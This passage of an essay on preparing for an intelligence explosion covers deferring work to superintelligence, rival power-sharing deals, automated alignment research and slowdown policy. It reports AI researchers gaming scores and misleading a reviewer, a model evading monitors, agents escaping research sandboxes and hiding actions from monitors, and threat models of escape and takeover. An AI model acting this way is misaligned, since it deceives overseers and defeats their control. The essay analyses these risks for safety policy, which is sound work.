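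*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that nobody can say where a trustworthy best guess ends and suspended judgement should begin. It rejects only the most extreme version of cluelessness, so it leaves open that many real decisions call for suspended judgement. *A case for ignoring unawareness* considers a more practical reply. If the argument for cluelessness is right, we have no good reason to choose any action over another, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people also have reasons to act that don't depend on total consequences, such as honesty and compassion, and that those would still apply. The essay finds this answer fairly convincing.

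According to *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, DiGiovanni requires us to expect that an ideal, fully informed judge would prefer one action to another. The essay points out that we could form this expectation indirectly, for example by looking at what later and better-informed people have thought of similar measures. They have mostly been glad of vaccines and independent courts, and much less often of secret police. This evidence is rough, because the people judging a measure have grown up in the world it helped to create, but it favours some general measures over others.

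It also suggests how to revise the plan for AI advisers. The government could give the courts, the legislature and the opposition AI systems as good as its own, and make its own systems refuse to help anyone avoid an election. If this limits the added chance of dictatorship to between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points, and the advisers still reduce the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the plan does more good than harm across the whole range. The government still has to worry about effects nobody has listed, but it no longer has to guess whether the known effects do more harm than good.

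## Leaving the problems to aligned superintelligence

A government could spend years working out how AI advisers should serve its courts and its opposition, and a far more capable AI might then produce a better design in an afternoon. Some people conclude that preparing for anything except alignment is a waste of effort. They argue that if superintelligence is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers didn't intend, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, they say, people can ask it to deal with engineered viruses, the rights of digital beings and everything else, and it will do a better job than anyone could today.

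In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving problems to aligned superintelligence. They think the all-or-nothing view behind this approach is common among people who expect superintelligence, and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and METR founder Beth Barnes as examples. I. J. Good expressed a similar idea when he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make. In July 2023, OpenAI also planned to hand much of the work on alignment to AI. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one. The team was given four years, but OpenAI disbanded it in less than a year.

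The argument leaves out the period before superintelligence arrives, when AI may already be powerful enough to cause most of the problems but not to solve them. It is also vague about who will be asking the superintelligence for help. This matters because an aligned superintelligence reliably does what its users intend, and a dictator would intend very different things from a parliament.

### When waiting is the right choice

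Deferring a problem is sometimes correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand when AI may soon do it far faster. Suppose a team of chemists finds one promising drug a year, and in three years AI starts finding a hundred a year. After ten years, 3 of the roughly 700 promising drugs found will have come from the chemists' first three years of work.

Those three drugs could still reach some patients sooner. If clinical trials take six years, a drug the chemists find in the first year could be on sale about two years before any that AI finds. So waiting has a downside even in this case, but probably not a big enough one to justify hiring thousands more chemists.

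MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, because both will probably come late in the explosion. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies, in case either affects something more urgent.

### Problems that come before the help

During an intelligence explosion, a president or the head of an AI company might use AI well short of superintelligence to take complete control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before the danger of AI taking over by itself, since AI could take over more easily with help from people who already have power. If the president or company head succeeded, nobody could ask a later superintelligence to restore democracy, because the people who had abolished it would control the superintelligence.

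Other opportunities close before the problem arrives. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, has lasted almost 60 years, but its record may overstate how durable such agreements are. It has survived partly because hardly anyone could make money by breaking it, and an intelligence explosion might make breaking it profitable.

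AI researchers have influence that they will soon lose. They could agree not to work at any company that crosses certain lines, and today such a company would struggle to replace them. Once AI does the research, the company could do without them.

Some preparations are slow because they involve people. The next American presidential term runs from January 2029 to January 2033, and all nine doublings in the worked example with r = 1.39 would take just over a third of it. Voters who want someone responsible in charge therefore have to choose that person before they know whether an explosion is coming. Even with perfect advice, a president who has never thought about the subject may not learn enough in time to judge it.

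People can sometimes make deferral work by postponing the problem itself. For example, governments could agree that nobody will send missions to settle other solar systems for now, which would give them time to ask a superintelligence how to govern settlement before anyone claims the nearest stars. But they would have to agree to this in advance.

Early work can also affect who gets help from superintelligence. If only a few executives can consult it, it will solve the problems they care about, and everyone else will struggle to hold them to account. MacAskill and Moorhouse want much wider access, but without letting everyone design biological weapons. They also want developers to decide early what character AI advisers should have. An adviser that flatters a politician and helps him pursue his own interests would be far less useful to the public than one that questions his plans.

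MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to get helpful superintelligence earlier. In the comments on the paper, Moorhouse explained that he didn't want to speed up the most advanced AI in general. A reader replied that nobody can be sure the superintelligence will be helpful, and that people could take the recommendation as permission to hurry. Moorhouse's clarification is reasonable, but a company that wants to move fast may well quote the recommendation without it.

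### A deal that rivals can make only beforehand

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, the winner will control everything, and one of them has a 20% chance of winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that this side should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. The expected share is the same, but most people would rather be sure of having enough than risk ending up with nothing.

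For example, if the value of a share is its square root, each extra bit is worth less than the last. The guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. The stronger side also gains from a deal.

| | Weaker side | Stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning everything | 20% | 80% |
| Value of the race | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Value of a guaranteed share of the same size | 0.45 | 0.89 |
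| Smallest guaranteed share worth accepting | 4% | 64% |

Any split that gives the weaker side between 4% and 36% leaves both sides better off than racing. But once the stronger side has won, keeping its promise would leave it with 0.89 instead of 1, so it no longer has a selfish reason to share. A superintelligence that arrives after the race can't recreate the uncertainty that made the deal attractive.

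The two sides also have to agree roughly on their chances. If each side values a share of the total at the share's square root, a side that thinks its chance of winning is p will accept no less than p² of the total. If both sides think they have an 80% chance, each demands at least 64%, and no deal can satisfy both. Each would have to lower its estimate to about 70% for a deal to be possible.

Fear of losing control of AI would make a deal easier. Suppose each side still thinks it would beat the other 80% of the time, but also sees a 30% chance that the race ends with neither in control. Each would then put its chance of winning everything at only 56%, and would accept a deal that gave it about 31%. This assumes that the deal removes the danger, for instance by letting both sides slow down.

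The calculation doesn't work for leaders who care only about ruling the whole world, or who find any share for the other side intolerable. They would rather gamble. Even leaders who want to share need some way to make the winner keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit this is very difficult, though they think AI could help.

### If alignment is unlikely

These replies matter less to someone who expects superintelligence to be misaligned. One reader, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90%, objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse had assumed without evidence that people can align or control superintelligence. He thought the only practical course was to stop anyone from building it, which would also make most of their other preparations unnecessary.

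Moorhouse answered by comparing two people who agree about how much difference extra work would make, but one thinks a takeover is 60% likely and the other thinks it is 1% likely. The first should consider work against takeover 60 times as important as the second does. But other preparation is useful only if there is no takeover, so the first should consider it 40/99, or about 0.4 times, as important as the second does.

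With the reader's figure of 90%, the same calculation gives 10/99, or about a tenth. That is a good reason to move most people and money to preventing takeover, but it doesn't make everything else pointless. If the reader is right that nobody can align superintelligence, his objection is stronger, because extra work on alignment would achieve nothing. The case for relying on aligned superintelligence would also fail.

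### Using AI that is not yet superintelligent

AI systems well short of superintelligence could do much of the preparing during the explosion, so people don't have to choose between preparing by themselves now and waiting for superintelligence. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt make this case in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) and call for speeding up three kinds of application: tools for understanding what is happening, such as automated forecasting; tools for reaching and checking agreements; and tools aimed at particular dangers, such as systems that screen for new pandemic viruses.

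Companies will build many of these tools anyway, so extra effort might bring one forward by only a few months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this could still matter a great deal because it could change the order in which abilities arrive. If AI can help design a virus in month 14 but AI screening isn't ready until month 16, criminals have two months to use AI this way before the screening is in place. Bringing the screening forward by three months closes that gap. A delay of the same length does more harm later in an accelerating takeoff, because AI improves more in the meantime.

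Developers can start on some of this before the underlying AI is good enough. They can collect examples of good work for later systems to learn from, write tests of success, and persuade AI companies to reserve computing power. If a company could run 20 million automated researchers, as in the earlier estimate, reserving 1% of that capacity for safety would provide 200,000 safety researchers. But the other 99% might be making AI more capable, so safety could still fall behind.

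Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on such applications. One attraction is that a small group can build a useful tool without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one often requires broad agreement. But better coordination tools could also help a clique stay in power, and a tool that makes promises credible could also make threats credible.

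### What automated alignment researchers have achieved

The most valuable application would probably be research on alignment itself, since it might determine whether people get an aligned superintelligence at all. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how a weak model can train a stronger one, a problem that resembles people supervising AI more capable than themselves. In seven days, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. After another five days, the AI researchers had closed 97%, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried their best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

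A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five AI researchers worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the result with the others before trying again.

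A method's score on a test was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If a model starts at 40% and reaches 70%, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests for each behaviour, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third scored zero. A separate program rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.

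The AI researchers found methods that helped with all ten behaviours, closing 26% to 96% of the gap. For every behaviour, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the AI researchers had never seen. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The AI researchers beat the best human idea in every case, after 6.4 hours on average. Running the AI researchers cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a person. Giving them a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

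Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI researchers made about 150 attempts and counted the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about 8 points better than it is. Anthropic reports that its AI researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%.

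Chen and colleagues then tested a case closer to an intelligence explosion. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that was only partway through its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive, but the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about two months of progress at the recent pace. In a fast takeoff, the supervising system could be much further behind.

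These tasks were also unusually easy to automate because good tests already existed, whereas nobody has a test for a kind of misbehaviour that hasn't appeared yet. Some failures may show up only when AI works on its own for days, and studying them would take much longer. If each experiment took a week, testing 150 methods five at a time would take 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. Automated research could speed up both and still leave alignment further behind.

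### Whether people can check the work

Where no good test exists, someone has to judge whether the research is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors, argues that automated research can be dangerous in such cases because people's judgement is flawed and they can miss errors. People might then train the next system with a method that only seems to work.

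Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) in the August experiment. In most of these, the AI researchers resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden method. The monitor found the cheating partly by reading the AI researchers' written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that future models may not reveal their intentions in their reasoning.

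There is already some evidence of this problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and sometimes evaded monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings may be true, but fewer flags are less reassuring when the model is better at avoiding notice.

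Audits before release can miss serious problems too. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Chan and colleagues say that using AI to oversee AI reliably is an unsolved problem, and warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. If the system doing alignment research is misaligned, running a million copies of it makes the problem worse.

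Readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper also disagreed about how reliable the checks need to be. The reader who expected a takeover wanted at least "13 9s" of safety, or no more than one failure in ten trillion. Another reader thought this far too strict. He expected a misaligned system to get perhaps hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape, and thought catching it once would teach developers enough to take much more effective measures.

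The disagreement depends largely on what happens after developers first catch a system trying to escape. Suppose monitors stop 99% of escape attempts. If developers permanently withdraw the system the first time they catch it, it has a 1% chance of escaping. If they fix the fault they noticed and redeploy it, and it makes 100 attempts in all, its chance of escaping at least once rises to 63%. The 1% figure therefore depends on whether a company is willing to give up its best automated researcher during a race while its rivals keep theirs.

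## Preventing or slowing the explosion

Developers can withdraw a misbehaving system only while it is still too weak to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that the only useful plan is not to build one.

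### The case for a ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies don't directly specify a language model's goals. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the model scores well in training, and many different sets of goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a much more capable system would turn out to have goals its makers never intended. It could come into conflict with people without hating them, because it would have its own uses for energy and materials, and people might get in its way or build a rival. They think it would win any such conflict, even though nobody can say how, just as a beginner can't say how Kasparov will beat them at chess.

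Developers would therefore have to get the goals right beforehand, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers can't properly practise this. Developers can fix their mistakes while AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, but if their methods fail on the first system strong enough to do so, nobody gets a second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't repair after launch.

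Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which nobody could keep more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient AI algorithms, and its members would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Signing a treaty before an explosion is a form of preparation, so even Yudkowsky and Soares don't think every measure is useless. In the earlier test's terms, they think e is close to zero for everything except prevention.

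### What developers can learn from weaker systems

In "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022), Paul Christiano accepted that developers have to succeed the first time a system is able to take over, but argued that they can still learn from earlier failures. Similarly, a pilot's first landing with passengers has to go well, but she has already practised in a simulator and an empty plane.

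Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*, thought its argument depended on AI improving in a sudden leap, and that they hadn't shown this would happen. William MacAskill made a similar complaint. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, developers can study its faults and use it to help check the next one.

A defender of the book can reply that even gradual progress includes a first system that could rebel successfully. A weaker system with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because its rebellion would fail, so its good behaviour is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

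Recent events give some support to both sides. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far too weak to take over the world, and OpenAI learned enough from them to redesign its monitoring. But the company found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, so such lessons may become less reliable as systems improve.

Suppose there are ten generations between today's systems and one that could overpower humanity. If safety methods have a 90% chance of carrying over from each generation to the next, they have about a 35% chance of lasting through all ten. If the chance is 99% each time, they have about a 90% chance of lasting. Nobody knows the real chance per generation, but it is probably higher when the steps are small and developers have longer to study each system. Even someone who rejects the case for a ban therefore has a reason to want a slower explosion.

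### Three ways to slow it down

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to do this.

The first is for the leading country to build a large lead and then use it to proceed cautiously during the period of fastest change. The current American lead is small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones. Several American companies also share the lead, so if OpenAI stopped for six months, Anthropic would probably overtake it long before a Chinese company did. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the leading country could keep its lead by agreement if it credibly promised to share power and benefits afterwards, which is the same kind of deal as the one between rivals discussed earlier.

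Governments could also pass rules that are justified for other reasons and also slow progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention compulsory testing before release, and protections for AI systems that have a reasonable claim to moral status. Such measures can use up computing power. For example, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that it monitors, so a fixed number of chips would do about a sixth less work. Rules like this would probably need international agreement, since otherwise they might help the countries that ignored them.

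The third suggestion is to start the explosion earlier. If developers find more of the possible software improvements before AI takes over the research, fewer remain for the feedback loop, and the loop reaches the limits of computing power sooner. Suppose software can improve 512-fold in total, which is nine doublings, and r is 1.39. If all nine doublings happen after the onset, progress becomes about 11 times as fast as it was at the onset. If people complete four of them beforehand, it becomes only about four times as fast.

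This would make the explosion gentler but also bring it closer. A government that needs three years to build a vaccine factory might do worse with a mild explosion in two years than with a violent one in five. The idea also conflicts with the other two in practice, because any company that wants to hurry can claim to be spreading out the change.

### Limits on capabilities

Chan and colleagues suggest more direct controls. Governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, or require companies to add safeguards before they continue. Governments could also work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular automated research jobs without shutting down the whole building. Some tests might have to run on computers with no outside connection.

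A limit on capabilities needs a measurement that companies can't easily manipulate. If the government allowed a gain of 15 points a year on some index, a company could train its models to score badly on it, or keep its best model for internal research. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ, and plans to publish its own progress. But a model can become much better at using tools or carrying out long tasks without getting any better at predicting text, so a limit based mainly on perplexity would miss many important improvements.

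Countries that agree to such limits also need to check that others are keeping to them. Inspectors could probably find a large new data centre from its electricity use. A software-driven explosion is harder to spot, because a data centre running a million automated researchers may look much the same from outside as one serving a million customers. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop verification tools before they reach an agreement. They cite *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors for the AI Futures Project, on verification and how states might deter one another from scaling up automated research.

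### How much a waiting period would help

Dario Amodei has proposed a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. The company could still use the model for safety work in the meantime. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

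The table shows how such waits would affect the worked example with r at 1.39, assuming that every improvement has to wait and that older systems keep doing research in the meantime.

| Wait before a new system may do research | Time until software is 512 times better | Speed of progress at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| 14 days | 21 months | 7 times today's |
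| 90 days | 34 months | 3 times today's |

A 90-day wait before each new system starts improving its successor doubles the time available and prevents most of the acceleration. The wait has a greater effect late in the explosion, when systems would otherwise start this work within days. Like any minimum generation time, it also rules out infinite growth.

Fourteen days gain less than four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it ought to stop the car. His criticism is roughly right about the 14 days, but much less so about the 90-day rule, if every company had to follow it. Whether slowing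 down is enough again depends on how much people can use the extra time to learn from weaker systems where the danger lies.

The 90-day rule also has a loophole. It would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, so a company could make many small improvements and use each one immediately. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add up the small gains over time.

### What companies have tried

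In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement addressed to the American government. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself.

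OpenAI slowed down twice that summer and autumn, both times because of security problems. The table also includes Anthropic's later delay, described earlier.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
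| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

When OpenAI described the first pause on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. It restarted that run ten days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the September pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. During those three weeks, a rival that had slowed down because it thought OpenAI was still paused would have been mistaken.

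In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. Amodei had become convinced that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

Their agreement was only general, and by the end of November Anthropic and OpenAI were still proposing different kinds of limit. Amodei wanted regulators to block the training or use of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he didn't say where the thresholds should be. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, which society could relax as safety measures improved. They argued that people could lose control of even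 a perfectly aligned system.

Anthropic's delay is also only partial. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to make up some but not all of the lost time. He has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January.

Zvi Mowshowitz has a more basic complaint about Anthropic's attempt to compete at the frontier while setting an example that other companies will copy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that this encourages them to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place. If so, the commercial case for Anthropic's strategy would be weaker, but staying in second place would slow the frontier only if the leading company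 also held back.

### What governments have agreed

If restraint is voluntary, one company can endanger everyone by ignoring it. Amodei now says only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

The American government hasn't gone that far. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes the accord's promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Its auditors might notice a company taking dangerous shortcuts, but those promises don't limit how fast anyone may improve AI.

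Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The two sides planned another exchange by November. A reporting channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who already know one another could negotiate faster in an emergency. But neither country has promised the other that it will slow down.

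Trump opposes slowing AI development. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and vowed never to "stifle" AI. There is a serious case for this position. Slowing down gives up real benefits to avoid a danger that may never appear, and it could hand the lead to China. Because his administration would have to enforce any American limit on the pace of development, proposals like Amodei's may have to wait until he changes his mind or leaves office.

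Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He is right that companies can hold back individual models without slowing everyone down, and a company usually knows more about its own model's faults than a regulator does. Delaying a launch protects customers, but it doesn't necessarily slow the feedback loop, because the company can keep using the model internally to build the next one.

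### Whether a rival would overtake

ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the United States' lead less than people assume. Chinese companies stay close behind American ones partly by training on the outputs of American models, copying methods that American companies have already proved, and reading about promising techniques. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for something to copy, so the gap might hardly change.

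A restriction on computing power is riskier. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a company that gives up half of its chips loses much less than half of its progress. At the combined growth rate of training runs and algorithms given earlier, about 13.5-fold a year, halving the computing power for training sets a company back about three months, and cutting it by 90% more than ten. The 50% cut would use up about half of the American lead, and the 90% cut would use up all of it unless China slowed down too.

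These estimates assume that nobody's progress is accelerating. Suppose American companies reach the point at which an explosion could begin but keep to today's pace. A rival reaches the same point seven months later, with just as many chips, and lets the loop run with r at 1.39. The rival overtakes them about 20 months after they chose to hold back. These assumptions favor the rival, since China is short of chips and would have less to copy. Even so, the scenario suggests that a country could slow down alone for a year or more, but not indefinitely.

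Amodei wants to keep controls on chip exports while negotiating with China. The controls would protect the US lead but might make an agreement harder to reach. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes his concern that an authoritarian government might secretly break an agreement. A country with a seven-month lead would still have time to respond if inspectors could catch a violation within three months, but honest countries would take a much bigger risk if it took inspectors a year.

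### Whether a pause stores up a faster jump

A pause in training may delay the explosion but make it faster. If companies stop training but keep buying chips, and their stock of chips doubles every year, then after two years they can run four times as many automated researchers as they could have before the pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope to achieve the opposite by starting the explosion earlier so that it goes more slowly.

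The risk of a sudden jump in capabilities after a pause depends on what people pause. A ban on large training runs alone lets both chips and ideas accumulate. A yearly limit on capability gains would still apply after the pause, so companies couldn't use everything they had accumulated at once. Yudkowsky and Soares would also restrict chips and research, which leaves less to accumulate but requires far more policing. Pauses of 11 days or six weeks are too short for much to accumulate.

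People may also learn enough during a pause to make a faster explosion safer. Suppose two years of work halves the chance of losing control, while the extra chips raise it by a quarter. The chance still falls by more than a third. If the work achieves nothing, the pause raises the chance by a quarter.

### Who would control the brakes

An office that can stop AI research can also stop some companies and spare others, which is the abuse that Chan and colleagues warn about. Being spared would be extremely valuable during an intelligence explosion, because even a few months' head start could leave the favoured company far ahead of the rest.

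The companies calling for rules have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, now has public shareholders. But the rules Amodei proposes would exempt smaller companies, so they would be a poor way to keep newcomers out and would slow the leaders more than the companies trying to catch up.

A government could reduce the danger by publishing the thresholds in advance, applying them to every company that reaches them, and letting companies challenge a decision in court. But a court case might take longer than the pause, so it might be better to let the regulator stop a company for 30 days and require a judge's approval to extend the restriction. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's. If they could publish their findings, officials would find it harder to invent or ignore a safety problem.

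### Cures that arrive later

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing AI development would lead to more deaths from disease.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one in six of these deaths, a slowdown that delays this by a year would result in about 10 million more deaths. With more than eight billion people alive, that is the same expected loss as a 0.12% chance that everyone dies. The delay would therefore save lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce the danger from 10% to 9% should readily support the delay, but someone who thinks the danger was never above 0.1% should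 oppose it.

Governments can keep more of AI's benefits by slowing only the most dangerous work. A limit on using new models to build their successors wouldn't stop biologists from using existing models to look for drugs. Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments could steer AI towards treatments for neglected diseases, for instance by offering prizes or reserving computing power. Medicine would still lose whatever the next generation of models could have contributed.

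### What people do with the extra time

Amodei thinks a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use the time to strengthen their safeguards. He wants them to improve their security and other operations, alignment research, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but this number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were.

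OpenAI's September pause is a more informative example. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. According to its account, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it resumed training, so 11 days were enough to do something useful. It also said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would have hidden their activity from its monitors. But in an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't verified this.

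Eleven days is too short to help with preparations that take years. Suppose a vaccine factory takes three years to build and an explosion would otherwise begin in two and a half. Delaying the explosion by a year gives the government time to finish the factory if construction begins within the next six months. If ministers respond to the delay by putting off the decision for a year, the factory will again open six months too late. By then, companies may also have more chips, and the leading country may have used up its lead.
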